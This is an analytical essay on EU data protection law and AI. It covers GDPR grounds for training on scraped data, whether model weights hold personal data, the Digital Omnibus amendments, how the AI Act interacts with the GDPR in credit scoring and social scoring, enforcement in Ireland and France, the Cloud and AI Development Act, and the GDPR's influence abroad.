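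The test has three steps. First, the controller must have a legitimate interest, meaning one that is lawful, clearly stated and real. This is rarely difficult for an AI developer. The EDPB's opinion on AI models, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request, gives a conversational assistant and a fraud detection system as examples.

Next, the processing must be necessary for that interest. A developer can plausibly say that a chatbot needs a wide range of text, but the chatbot hardly needs home addresses or phone numbers. If the developer could filter these out, or skip sites such as people-search directories, without making the model noticeably worse, collecting them is not necessary.

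The last step weighs the developer's interest against those of the people in the data. Someone who asked for advice on a forum in 2009 could not have expected a company to train a chatbot on the post. The concern is greater for a child's post and smaller for a politician's published speech. Safeguards can change the balance. The EDPB suggests respecting websites' instructions to scrapers, letting people opt out, and leaving them time to do so between collection and training. But many people appear in scraped text because somebody else wrote about them, and they are unlikely to learn of the scraping in time. A developer that chooses its sources carefully and removes identifiers therefore has a reasonable case, while one that copies everything and offers an opt-out only to its own users has a weak one.

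Sensitive data are a harder problem because Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits their use unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions. One exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" about themselves, but it does not cover a blog post about a neighbour's illness. A large scrape of the web will almost certainly contain such posts, even if the developer tries to avoid them.

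### The trained model

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers it uses to calculate its answers. Developers can then delete the training text and distribute only the weights. If the weights contain personal data, anyone who stores a copy may be processing data about strangers. For example, a hospital that downloads a free model to summarise its records might be responsible under the GDPR for biographical details in the model that came from the web.

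Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that language models contain no personal data. A model breaks text into tokens, which are often only parts of words, and stores statistical relationships between them rather than statements about anyone. Researchers can sometimes extract training text, but the authority considered the effort too great for the model to count as containing personal data. In its view, people can exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself. It also argued that training a model unlawfully does not by itself make it unlawful to use the model.

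The main difficulty for this view is memorisation, which ICLE, a US think tank, defines as a model reproducing a sequence from its training data exactly or nearly so. Developers reduce the risk by removing duplicates from the training data and filtering answers, but ICLE acknowledges that no technique rules out memorisation for every prompt.

The EDPB took a position between the extremes in its opinion, writing that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". A model is anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant that someone could extract personal data from it directly or obtain it through ordinary questions, deliberately or by accident. The developer has to document this, for example with the results of attempted attacks. If a model is not anonymous and its developer trained it unlawfully, another company that deploys it should check how the developer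 obtained the data. An authority can order corrective measures, up to deletion of the model.

Most commentators discussed these criteria, but Zanfir-Fortuna's Future of Privacy Forum essay focuses more on the EDPB's assessment of the model as a whole rather than the pieces of information inside it. She thinks the EDPB may have begun a shift, "intentionally or not", from regulating personal data to regulating "personal" AI models. She also points out that the opinion does not explore what a non-anonymous model would mean for people's rights.

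Her reading is plausible but somewhat overstated. The EDPB's test still depends on whether someone can obtain information about identifiable people, which is the ordinary question in data protection law. The consequence does change, because a few extractable biographies can bring an entire model under the GDPR.

She adds that regulators "ostensibly shelved" the opinion in 2025, since it did not seem to appear in any regulatory action. That fits the record of formal decisions, but the opinion may well have had some influence on Meta's case without being cited in one. The Irish authority had requested it while dealing with Meta. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, when Meta resumed training in May 2025 it had added de-identification, output filters and a better way to object.

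A copyright case brought the question back to Zanfir-Fortuna's attention. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German music rights society, against OpenAI. It found that song lyrics from the training data were "reproducibly contained and fixed in the model weights", and that the model was therefore a copy of them under copyright law. An appeal was pending when she wrote. The judgment counts against Hamburg's claim that a model holds only fragments, but it is weaker evidence that models contain most private individuals' data. A model is more likely to memorise text that is repeated often in its training data, and famous lyrics appear on many websites, while a person's address may appear only once.

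### Answers, corrections and erasure

If a chatbot's answer contains information about an identifiable person, that information is personal data even if the model's weights are not. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate, which is a problem for systems that produce likely text instead of looking up facts. In Poland, the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained that ChatGPT had invented details of his life. In April 2024 noyb, the privacy group founded by Max Schrems, filed a similar complaint in Austria. The EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce said in May 2024 that companies cannot justify violating the GDPR by arguing that compliance is technically impossible, but it described its views as preliminary.

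The duty can also fall on the user. *Generative AI* (2023), a paper by CEDPO, a European confederation of data protection organisations, warns businesses that they become liable if they reuse inaccurate personal data from ChatGPT. An example would be an employer that asked a chatbot about a job applicant and relied on an invented conviction.

People can ask a controller to correct or erase their data. A controller can find and change an entry in a database, but a model has no separate entry for a person, because what it learned about them is spread over many weights along with everything else. Retraining without the person's data is expensive, so a developer will usually prefer a filter that blocks certain answers. Under Hamburg's approach, a filter may be enough, since only the answers contain personal data. If the model itself contains personal data, the filter only hides what the person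 asked the developer to erase. The EDPB's silence on rights therefore leaves open whether a filter satisfies a request for erasure.

Zanfir-Fortuna expects AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf, to put further strain on data protection law. The law is meant to give people control over their information, while agents are meant to take over control in some situations.

### The Digital Omnibus

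In January 2025, Zanfir-Fortuna heard two European Commission representatives say publicly that the Commission did not intend to reopen the GDPR. Ten months later, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. Apart from the change to automated decisions, three of its amendments matter most for AI.

The first, Article 88c, says that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest. In the Commission's draft, a person's interests could still override a company's, and people would have an unconditional right to object, without Article 21's exception for compelling grounds.

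Another amendment would create an exception for sensitive data that end up in a training set or model despite efforts to keep them out. The developer would have to remove any such data it found or, if removal took disproportionate effort, stop the data from appearing in answers. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of slides on the proposal, lists a call for clarity on how far this exception for "incidental or residual" data extends.

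The third narrows the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that had no means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person, even if a later recipient could identify them. The Commission presented this as a consequence of the Court of Justice's *SRB* judgment of September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors and passed them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes instead of names. Legance's *Data Law* (2026) explains that Deloitte had no reasonable means of reversing the coding, so the same dataset could be personal data for the Board but not for Deloitte. The Court nevertheless held that the Board should have assessed its duty to inform people from its own position at the time it collected the comments.

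The proposal goes further than the judgment. The Court also said that impersonal data can become personal when a controller passes them to someone who can identify the people concerned. Zanfir-Fortuna reads the Commission's wording as allowing an organisation to publish such data, or share them with that recipient, without being subject to the GDPR. She adds that authorities would have little room to apply the Court's test case by case. The EDPB and the EDPS likewise concluded in February 2026 that the change contradicted the case law.

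Her broader concern is that the Omnibus "entertains the end of technology-neutral data protection law". The GDPR applies the same rules to a filing cabinet, a spreadsheet and a neural network, whereas the amendments set separate rules for AI systems. She presents this as a major policy shift but doesn't argue at length that it is wrong. One good reason to worry is that a company could face looser rules for the same use of data by adding an AI component.

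The EDPB already accepts that legitimate interests can cover AI training, but its opinions leave the outcome to each authority. Writing the rule into the GDPR would give developers more certainty across the EU, though how much more is doubtful, since the Commission's draft kept the balancing step that decides most disputes. Lokke Moerel, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, argues that the proposals on AI training create more issues than they simplify, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. EDRi objected to changes in the GDPR's core structure, and in March it welcomed the apparent removal of the new definition from the Council's first draft.

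The member states changed their minds about AI training during 2026. In April they explicitly opposed Article 88c, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, and the compromise text of 21 May still left it out, as Truth on the Market noted. But the Council's position, announced on 21 October in its press release *Digital rulebook* (2026), restored the clause as Article 88bis. The Council kept the existing definition of personal data. A Council of the EU paper describes a new Article 29a that would replace the Commission's proposed change. It would move parts of the GDPR's preamble on identifiability into the law itself and ask the EDPB for an opinion on pseudonymisation and anonymisation.

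Critics disagree about what Article 88bis would do. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls it "digital expropriation" and says that companies' interests would automatically prevail whenever they use data in the context of AI. It adds that the only safeguards named are already in the GDPR. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, describes a more limited change, in which Article 6 remains the legal ground and people can still object. If Rudl is right, an authority could still decide that a person's interests outweigh the developer's, so "automatically" is too strong. Even so, noyb has identified a real loss if the Council has replaced the Commission's unconditional right to object with the ordinary one.

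Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, although Germany's reported objections concerned cookies and the lack of an impact assessment. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). On 19 November, a coalition including the French human rights league LDH urged legislators in *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026) not to sacrifice people's rights to simplification. Rudl expects Parliament to agree on its position in February 2027, and it can then begin negotiating the final text with the Council and the Commission.

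## How the AI Act fits with the GDPR, and how EU rules compare with those elsewhere

A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants must follow both the GDPR and the AI Act. How the two laws fit together depends mainly on Article 2(7) of the AI Act.

### Article 2(7) and the Commission's guidelines

Under Article 2(7), the AI Act "shall not affect" the GDPR or three related laws: the regulation on data use by EU institutions, the ePrivacy Directive on electronic communications, and the Law Enforcement Directive on data use by police and prosecutors. A company that complies fully with the AI Act therefore still needs a legal ground for using personal data and must answer people's requests for access to their data. As adopted in 2024, the provision made exceptions for using sensitive data to correct bias and for reusing personal data in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI under a regulator's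 supervision.

According to *Recital 10* in its preamble, the Act also does not change the tasks and powers of data protection authorities, and people keep all their data protection rights, including those on solely automated decisions.

In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on the practices that the AI Act prohibits. They are not binding, but they show how the Commission interprets the Act. A year later, the Future of Privacy Forum began *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series of eight blog posts that examines the guidelines ban by ban. The Forum's staff pages list the first post under Zanfir-Fortuna, the second under Vincenzo Tiani, the third and seventh under Andreea Șerban, and the fourth and fifth under Bianca-Ioana Marcu. These lists may leave out co-authors.

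The Commission writes in the guidelines that the GDPR and related laws "remain unaffected and continue to apply alongside the AI Act". According to the first post, the Act's own phrase, "shall not affect", gives the GDPR priority, and the guidelines' wording is weaker. But the two phrases are nearly the same, and non-binding guidelines could not weaken the Act anyway. The important word is probably "alongside", because it suggests that the two laws have equal standing and leaves unclear which one a company should follow if they clash.

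Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), written by lawyers, reads the guidelines as treating the AI Act as *lex specialis* for AI systems, meaning a specific law that takes precedence over more general ones such as the GDPR. FPF's first *Red Lines* post rejects this view, saying that Article 2(7) does not make the Act *lex specialis*. The disagreement is smaller in practice than it sounds, because the Privacy World article also says that other laws can still prohibit what the AI Act permits. Recital 38 supports FPF's position, since it uses the term only for the rules on live biometric identification by police, in relation to the Law Enforcement Directive. The legislature would hardly have needed to do so if the whole Act already took precedence over data protection law.

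### A credit score under both laws

If a bank's software refuses every applicant who scores below a certain number, under Article 22 GDPR the bank must meet one of the article's exceptions, such as the applicant's explicit consent. It also has to explain the refusal and usually offer human review. Since the SCHUFA ruling, the same requirements apply to an agency that sells scores to the bank, if the bank draws strongly on them.

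Under the AI Act, a system that assesses people's creditworthiness is normally high-risk. The system's provider must manage its risks, control the quality of the data and design the system so that people can oversee it. A bank that uses the system must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent staff to oversee it.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them by amending the Act through the AI Omnibus (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). According to the Future of Privacy Forum, they will now apply from December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Until then, the GDPR and consumer credit law are the main laws governing ordinary AI credit scores. The delay makes Zanfir-Fortuna's thesis matter more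 in practice than it did when the EU adopted the Act.

The ban on social scoring, by contrast, has applied since February 2025. Șerban's *Red Lines* post sets out the Commission's conditions. The AI system must evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The score must also lead to one of two results:

- It causes worse treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from.
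- It causes treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

The Commission counts paying debts as social behaviour, so an ordinary credit score can easily meet the first part of the definition. Whether the bank breaks the law depends on which data it uses and what it does with the score. The ban allows a score based on income, debts and repayment history if its consequences are proportionate. Șerban's post also cites the Commission's example of a credit agency that uses unrelated personal characteristics to assess someone for a housing loan, which can be banned social scoring.

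Many cases could fall between these examples. A bank might find that people who often change their phone number repay less reliably. Even if that correlation is real, the Commission asks whether the data have an apparent connection to the purpose of the score, and it wants this assessed case by case. The Consumer Credit Directive is clearer about some data, forbidding lenders to use sensitive data or information from social networks to assess borrowers.

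The AI Act's ban on social scoring is unlikely to affect most lenders. Genicot (2025) explains in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era* that the legislature had China's Social Credit System in mind and did not intend to prohibit the everyday scoring that Europeans already face from banks, employers and welfare agencies.

The bank can comply with one law and still breach the other. It could buy a well-documented, carefully tested system but breach the GDPR because nobody has the authority to reconsider a refusal. It could also obtain explicit consent and offer proper human review, but breach the AI Act by using data so remote from lending that the score amounts to social scoring.

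The two laws differ most clearly when an employee is added to an automated decision. If a loan officer really decides each case, Article 22 of the GDPR may no longer apply. But the AI Act's ban on social scoring can still apply, because the score only has to play a sufficiently significant part in the decision. The system also remains high-risk under the Act.

Other posts in the series find similar gaps. The AI Act's ban on manipulative AI requires "significant harm", which is narrower, according to Tiani's *Red Lines* post, than the "significant effect" that brings a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. For example, using automated profiling to target voters could affect them significantly without harming them in the AI Act's sense. The post also says that complying with the GDPR can help a company show that its system is transparent and fair under the AI Act. A regulator would still have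 to check the AI Act's own conditions.

The ban on predicting crimes uses the GDPR's definition of profiling. It covers only predictions based solely on profiling or on an assessment of someone's personality. Marcu explains that police may use AI to support a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts about a crime, and that such a system is high-risk rather than banned. The ban can also apply to a bank that screens its customers for money laundering as the law requires. The same bank might therefore face one AI Act ban for its credit scores and another, with different conditions, for its money-laundering checks.

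### Can the two laws conflict?

The first *Red Lines* post asks which law prevails if the AI Act bans a practice that meets an exception in Article 22 of the GDPR. For example, the bank might score applicants on their social lives with every applicant's explicit consent. The AI Act bans the scoring, but because of the consent, Article 22 does not prohibit the decision. If the GDPR has priority, the bank might argue that it can go ahead.

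This argument probably fails. Article 22(2) lists situations in which the prohibition "shall not apply", but it does not give the bank a right to make automated decisions. The bank can obey both laws by not using the score. The AI Act does not affect the GDPR in this case, because every GDPR rule still applies to whatever the bank does with personal data.

The preamble also supports this. According to the text reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 45*, the Act should not affect practices that other EU laws prohibit. There is no similar statement about practices that other laws allow.

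A harder case would arise if a member state passed a law authorising automated fraud scores for benefit claimants. Article 22 of the GDPR allows this if the law contains suitable safeguards, but the scoring might still meet the AI Act's definition of social scoring. National law could then require a score that the AI Act bans. The conflict would be between national law and the AI Act, and EU law would take precedence.

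A company could also cite Article 1(3) of the GDPR, which says that the EU's data protection rules may not restrict the free movement of personal data within the EU. It would argue that the GDPR sets a maximum level of protection as well as a minimum, and that the AI Act cannot ban what the GDPR allows. But the Commission's guidelines justify the bans by the rights to equality and non-discrimination and the rights of the child, as well as by data protection.

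FPF's more practical concern is that the AI Act could ban systems that companies have already changed to satisfy a data protection authority. These authorities have allowed some facial recognition systems and treated certain problems with emotion recognition as fixable. This is a good reason for clearer guidance, although approval under the GDPR never guaranteed that a system complied with other laws.

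### Enforcement

A company that breaks one of the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR's maximum is €20 million or 4%. National authorities have been able to enforce the bans since August 2025, but the first *Red Lines* post reported in February 2026 that none had announced any action. Șerban's post, which FPF had published by early April, reported no action on social scoring either.

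Data protection authorities had already acted against some of the same practices. In September 2024 the Dutch authority fined Clearview AI more than €30 million under the GDPR over its facial recognition database. Clearview argued that the database helped law enforcement, but Marcu's post notes that the authority did not accept fighting crime as a legitimate interest of the company or its customers. The authority also found that the Dutch tax administration had unlawfully run a register of suspected fraudsters, with no legal ground and no properly defined purpose. These cases support Zanfir-Fortuna's claim that data protection law was applied to such practices first. They are weaker evidence that the bans are unnecessary, because a regulator had to examine each system's legal ground, whereas under a ban companies know in advance that they may not build such a system.

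Enforcement of the AI Act is also more scattered. Ireland's implementing bill, published on 4 February 2026, proposed a new AI Office to coordinate several existing regulators:

- The Central Bank would enforce the bans in the financial services it regulates.
- The Workplace Relations Commission would cover AI at work.
- The media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, would enforce certain bans on online platforms.
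- The Data Protection Commission would handle "certain parts" of the prohibited practices, which the bill did not specify.

An Irish bank accused of social scoring could have to answer for the same score to both the Central Bank, under the AI Act, and the Data Protection Commission, under the GDPR. In the Meta case, the Court of Justice gave competition authorities a duty to consult data protection authorities. That duty may well extend to financial regulators, but no court has confirmed this.

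France divides the work differently. Its data protection authority, the CNIL, monitors five of the AI Act's eight original bans, including those on scraping facial images and predicting crimes. The media and consumer protection regulators monitor the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people. Dividing enforcement by sector is normal in product safety law, and a financial regulator probably understands credit scores better than a data protection authority. But a company operating in several countries may get different answers from their regulators, because the AI Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's lead authority.

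The AI Omnibus changed the bans as well as the timetable. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists two new prohibitions and new enforcement powers for the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees general-purpose AI. During the negotiations, political groups in the European Parliament and several governments pushed for bans aimed at intimate deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, according to the first *Red Lines* post. More centralized enforcement may reduce the fragmentation, but it also gives more power to the Commission, which lacks the independence that the EU Charter requires of data protection authorities.

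The Commission and the EDPB began work in 2025 on joint guidelines about the two laws. In February 2026 FPF was still suggesting that the EDPB issue dedicated guidelines to help regulators apply the laws consistently. Such guidelines could quickly answer the Article 22 question. They could also clarify whether a bank can use one risk assessment for both laws, and whom regulators should consult before they decide. The AI Act and national legislation set the division of powers, so guidelines could not change it.

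### From controlling AI to promoting it

On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) to increase Europe's computing capacity and reduce its dependence on foreign technology. In the Future of Privacy Forum's *CADA*, Zanfir-Fortuna sees a change in EU policy. The AI Act treats AI mainly as a source of risk and puts duties on companies, whereas the parts of CADA on AI development and data centres put duties on governments and almost none on companies.

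Under the proposal, each member state would have to adopt a national cloud and AI strategy within a year, set up Centres for AI, and designate at least one zone with faster permits for data centres within six months. Selected frontier AI projects involving at least three member states would get computing power from public resources, subject to availability.

The proposal also refers to an "AI first" principle. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen introduced the idea in October 2025, saying that a company or public office facing a new problem should first ask how AI can help. Zanfir-Fortuna points out that the Commission has never clearly defined it. CADA refers to the definition in an earlier strategy, but that strategy describes "AI first" as a policy and gives no clear definition. The principle may be too vague to have much legal effect, but it could still influence how public bodies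 spend money.

The national strategies would affect data protection because they would have to include measures to make high-quality data available for AI development. Since the proposal elsewhere distinguishes personal from non-personal data, Zanfir-Fortuna reads "data" on its own as covering both. She sees this as building on the looser GDPR rules in the Digital Omnibus. But a duty on governments to remove "data bottlenecks" does not give a company a legal ground for training on personal data. If the final Omnibus leaves the GDPR mostly unchanged, the strategies will have to comply with it, for example by using anonymised or synthetic data.

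She compares CADA with two measures from 2025, America's AI Action Plan and Japan's AI Promotion Act. The American plan shares CADA's aims of faster data centre permits, more AI in government, and better access to computing power and data. Japan's Act, like CADA, requires a national plan. All three set tasks for governments and impose few duties on companies.

The comparison works for policy goals but is weak as a comparison of laws, because the American plan is executive policy that a president can replace, Japan's Act is a statute, and CADA is a proposal that Parliament and the Council can rewrite. Zanfir-Fortuna acknowledges that the three differ in nature. She also notes that the EU would be promoting AI with an AI safety law already in place, which may make the new measures easier to accept. A European developer could receive public computing power and still have to comply with the AI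 Act and the GDPR.

Some parts of CADA are also less like the American plan than others. Under the proposal, cloud companies that want the higher security ratings for public contracts could not use customers' data to train AI for foreign companies or governments. Cross-Border Data Forum's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* describes the proposal as, in significant part, an effort to end the dominance of US cloud companies, which makes its resemblance to an American plan odd.

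The word "U-turn" in her title is also a little strong. The AI Act was already meant to promote trustworthy AI, and the EU's Chips Act of 2023 combined public support with faster permits for semiconductor factories. CADA extends that kind of industrial policy to AI more than it reverses the AI Act. The postponement of the high-risk duties is better evidence of a change of direction, because it removes pressure from companies now.

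### The GDPR's influence abroad

In a January 2026 essay for the Future of Privacy Forum, Zanfir-Fortuna writes that most data protection laws adopted or updated since 2016, including those in California, Brazil, China and India, took much of their definition of personal data from the GDPR. She expects that if the EU narrowed its definition, the change would affect other countries over the following years.

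A narrower EU definition of personal data would not automatically change any foreign law. Imitation is the most likely way for it to spread, since legislators who once cited EU law to justify a broad definition could later cite it to justify a narrow one. Countries that want the EU to recognise their data protection as adequate would also have less reason to protect coded data more strictly than the EU does. Meanwhile, a company could hold a dataset that counted as personal in Brazil but not in the EU, and might follow the stricter law everywhere.

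The evidence for this influence is mostly the similarity of the texts. It doesn't show that countries would follow the EU in retreating from its definition as readily as they copied the original, and they have since built their own regulators and case law. California also changed what it borrowed, extending the definition to information about households. The immediate risk has fallen because the Council wants to keep the EU's existing definition.

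She also sees countries adopting laws that resemble the EU's newer digital rules. Japan's law on competition in mobile software, in effect since December 2025, has much in common with the Digital Markets Act. Brazil passed a law on children's online safety but departed from the EU's approach by having its data protection authority enforce it. That comes closer than most of the EU's digital laws to giving such authorities the central role she wants.

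Her outlook for the previous year, Future of Privacy Forum's *What to Expect in Global Privacy in 2025* (2025), collected forecasts from colleagues and described a different pace of AI legislation in each of three regions. Josh Lee Kok Thong expected a "possible cooling down" in the Asia-Pacific region, with governments working on tools for testing AI and tracing its output instead of major new laws. Maria Badillo expected legislation to speed up in Latin America, led by Brazil. Europe would concentrate on implementing the AI Act. Tiani warned that having several authorities in one country would test their ability to coordinate.

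The forecasts had mixed results. Japan, one of the countries Lee expected to slow down, passed its AI Promotion Act that year, although the law's light duties fit his broader point about moderation. Brazil ended 2025 without its comprehensive AI law. In Europe, Andreea Șerban had expected the EU to concentrate on existing laws rather than propose new ones, but by November the Commission was proposing to amend both the AI Act and the GDPR.

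"Speed" is also a rough measure, because it reflects how quickly countries pass laws and captures little of what the laws require. A country that quickly adopts a law promoting AI and one that quickly adopts a ban would both look fast. Grouping countries by region also hides large differences. The Asia-Pacific group includes both China, which has binding rules on generative AI, and Singapore, which relies mostly on voluntary frameworks.
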